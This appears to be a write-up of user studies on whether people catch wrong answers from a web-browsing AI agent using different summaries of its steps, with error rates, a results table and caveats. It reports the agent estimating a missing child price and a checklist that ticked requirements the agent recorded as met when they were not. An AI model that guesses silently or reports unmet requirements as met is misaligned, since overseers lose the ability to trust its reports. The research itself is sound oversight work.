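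In the first study, participants used the agent's existing display, which lists its actions with screenshots and summaries. The final result was wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten searches for recipes and ten of twelve calculations of the savings from annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium calculations, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed. Many participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive.

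The second study compared three shorter summaries that the researchers made by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants caught 39 per cent of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the text and 65 per cent with the checklist. The checklist took the longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the errors were to find.

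People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still get one step wrong, for example by looking up the right museum but reading the wrong price. A flowchart that shows only the plan would not show that mistake.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the agent's full record, so that clicking on a requirement opened the relevant text and screenshot. Each participant judged four finished answers with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could search the web themselves. They rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

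| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 (72.9%) | 37 (77.1%) |
| Wrong answers caught, of 24 | 13 | 13 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when people caught an error | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Average confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The paper doesn't list the number of wrong answers people caught, but its published averages imply 13 with each display, so the new display didn't help them stop more errors. Accuracy rose slightly only because people wrongly rejected two correct answers with the original display and none with the new one.

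The new display may have saved time, but there were so few participants that the plausible range for the effect includes no saving. The rise in confidence among people who missed an error is only slightly more certain, since its range begins just above zero. Many participants also repeated the agent's search themselves, which could have hidden a benefit of the display. They said they wouldn't do this for everyday tasks.

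Part of the extra confidence may have come from the checklist's green ticks. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it wasn't. A person who trusted the ticks would therefore have been most reassured when the agent had made a mistake without recording it. Showing the same checklist with and without ticks would test this explanation.
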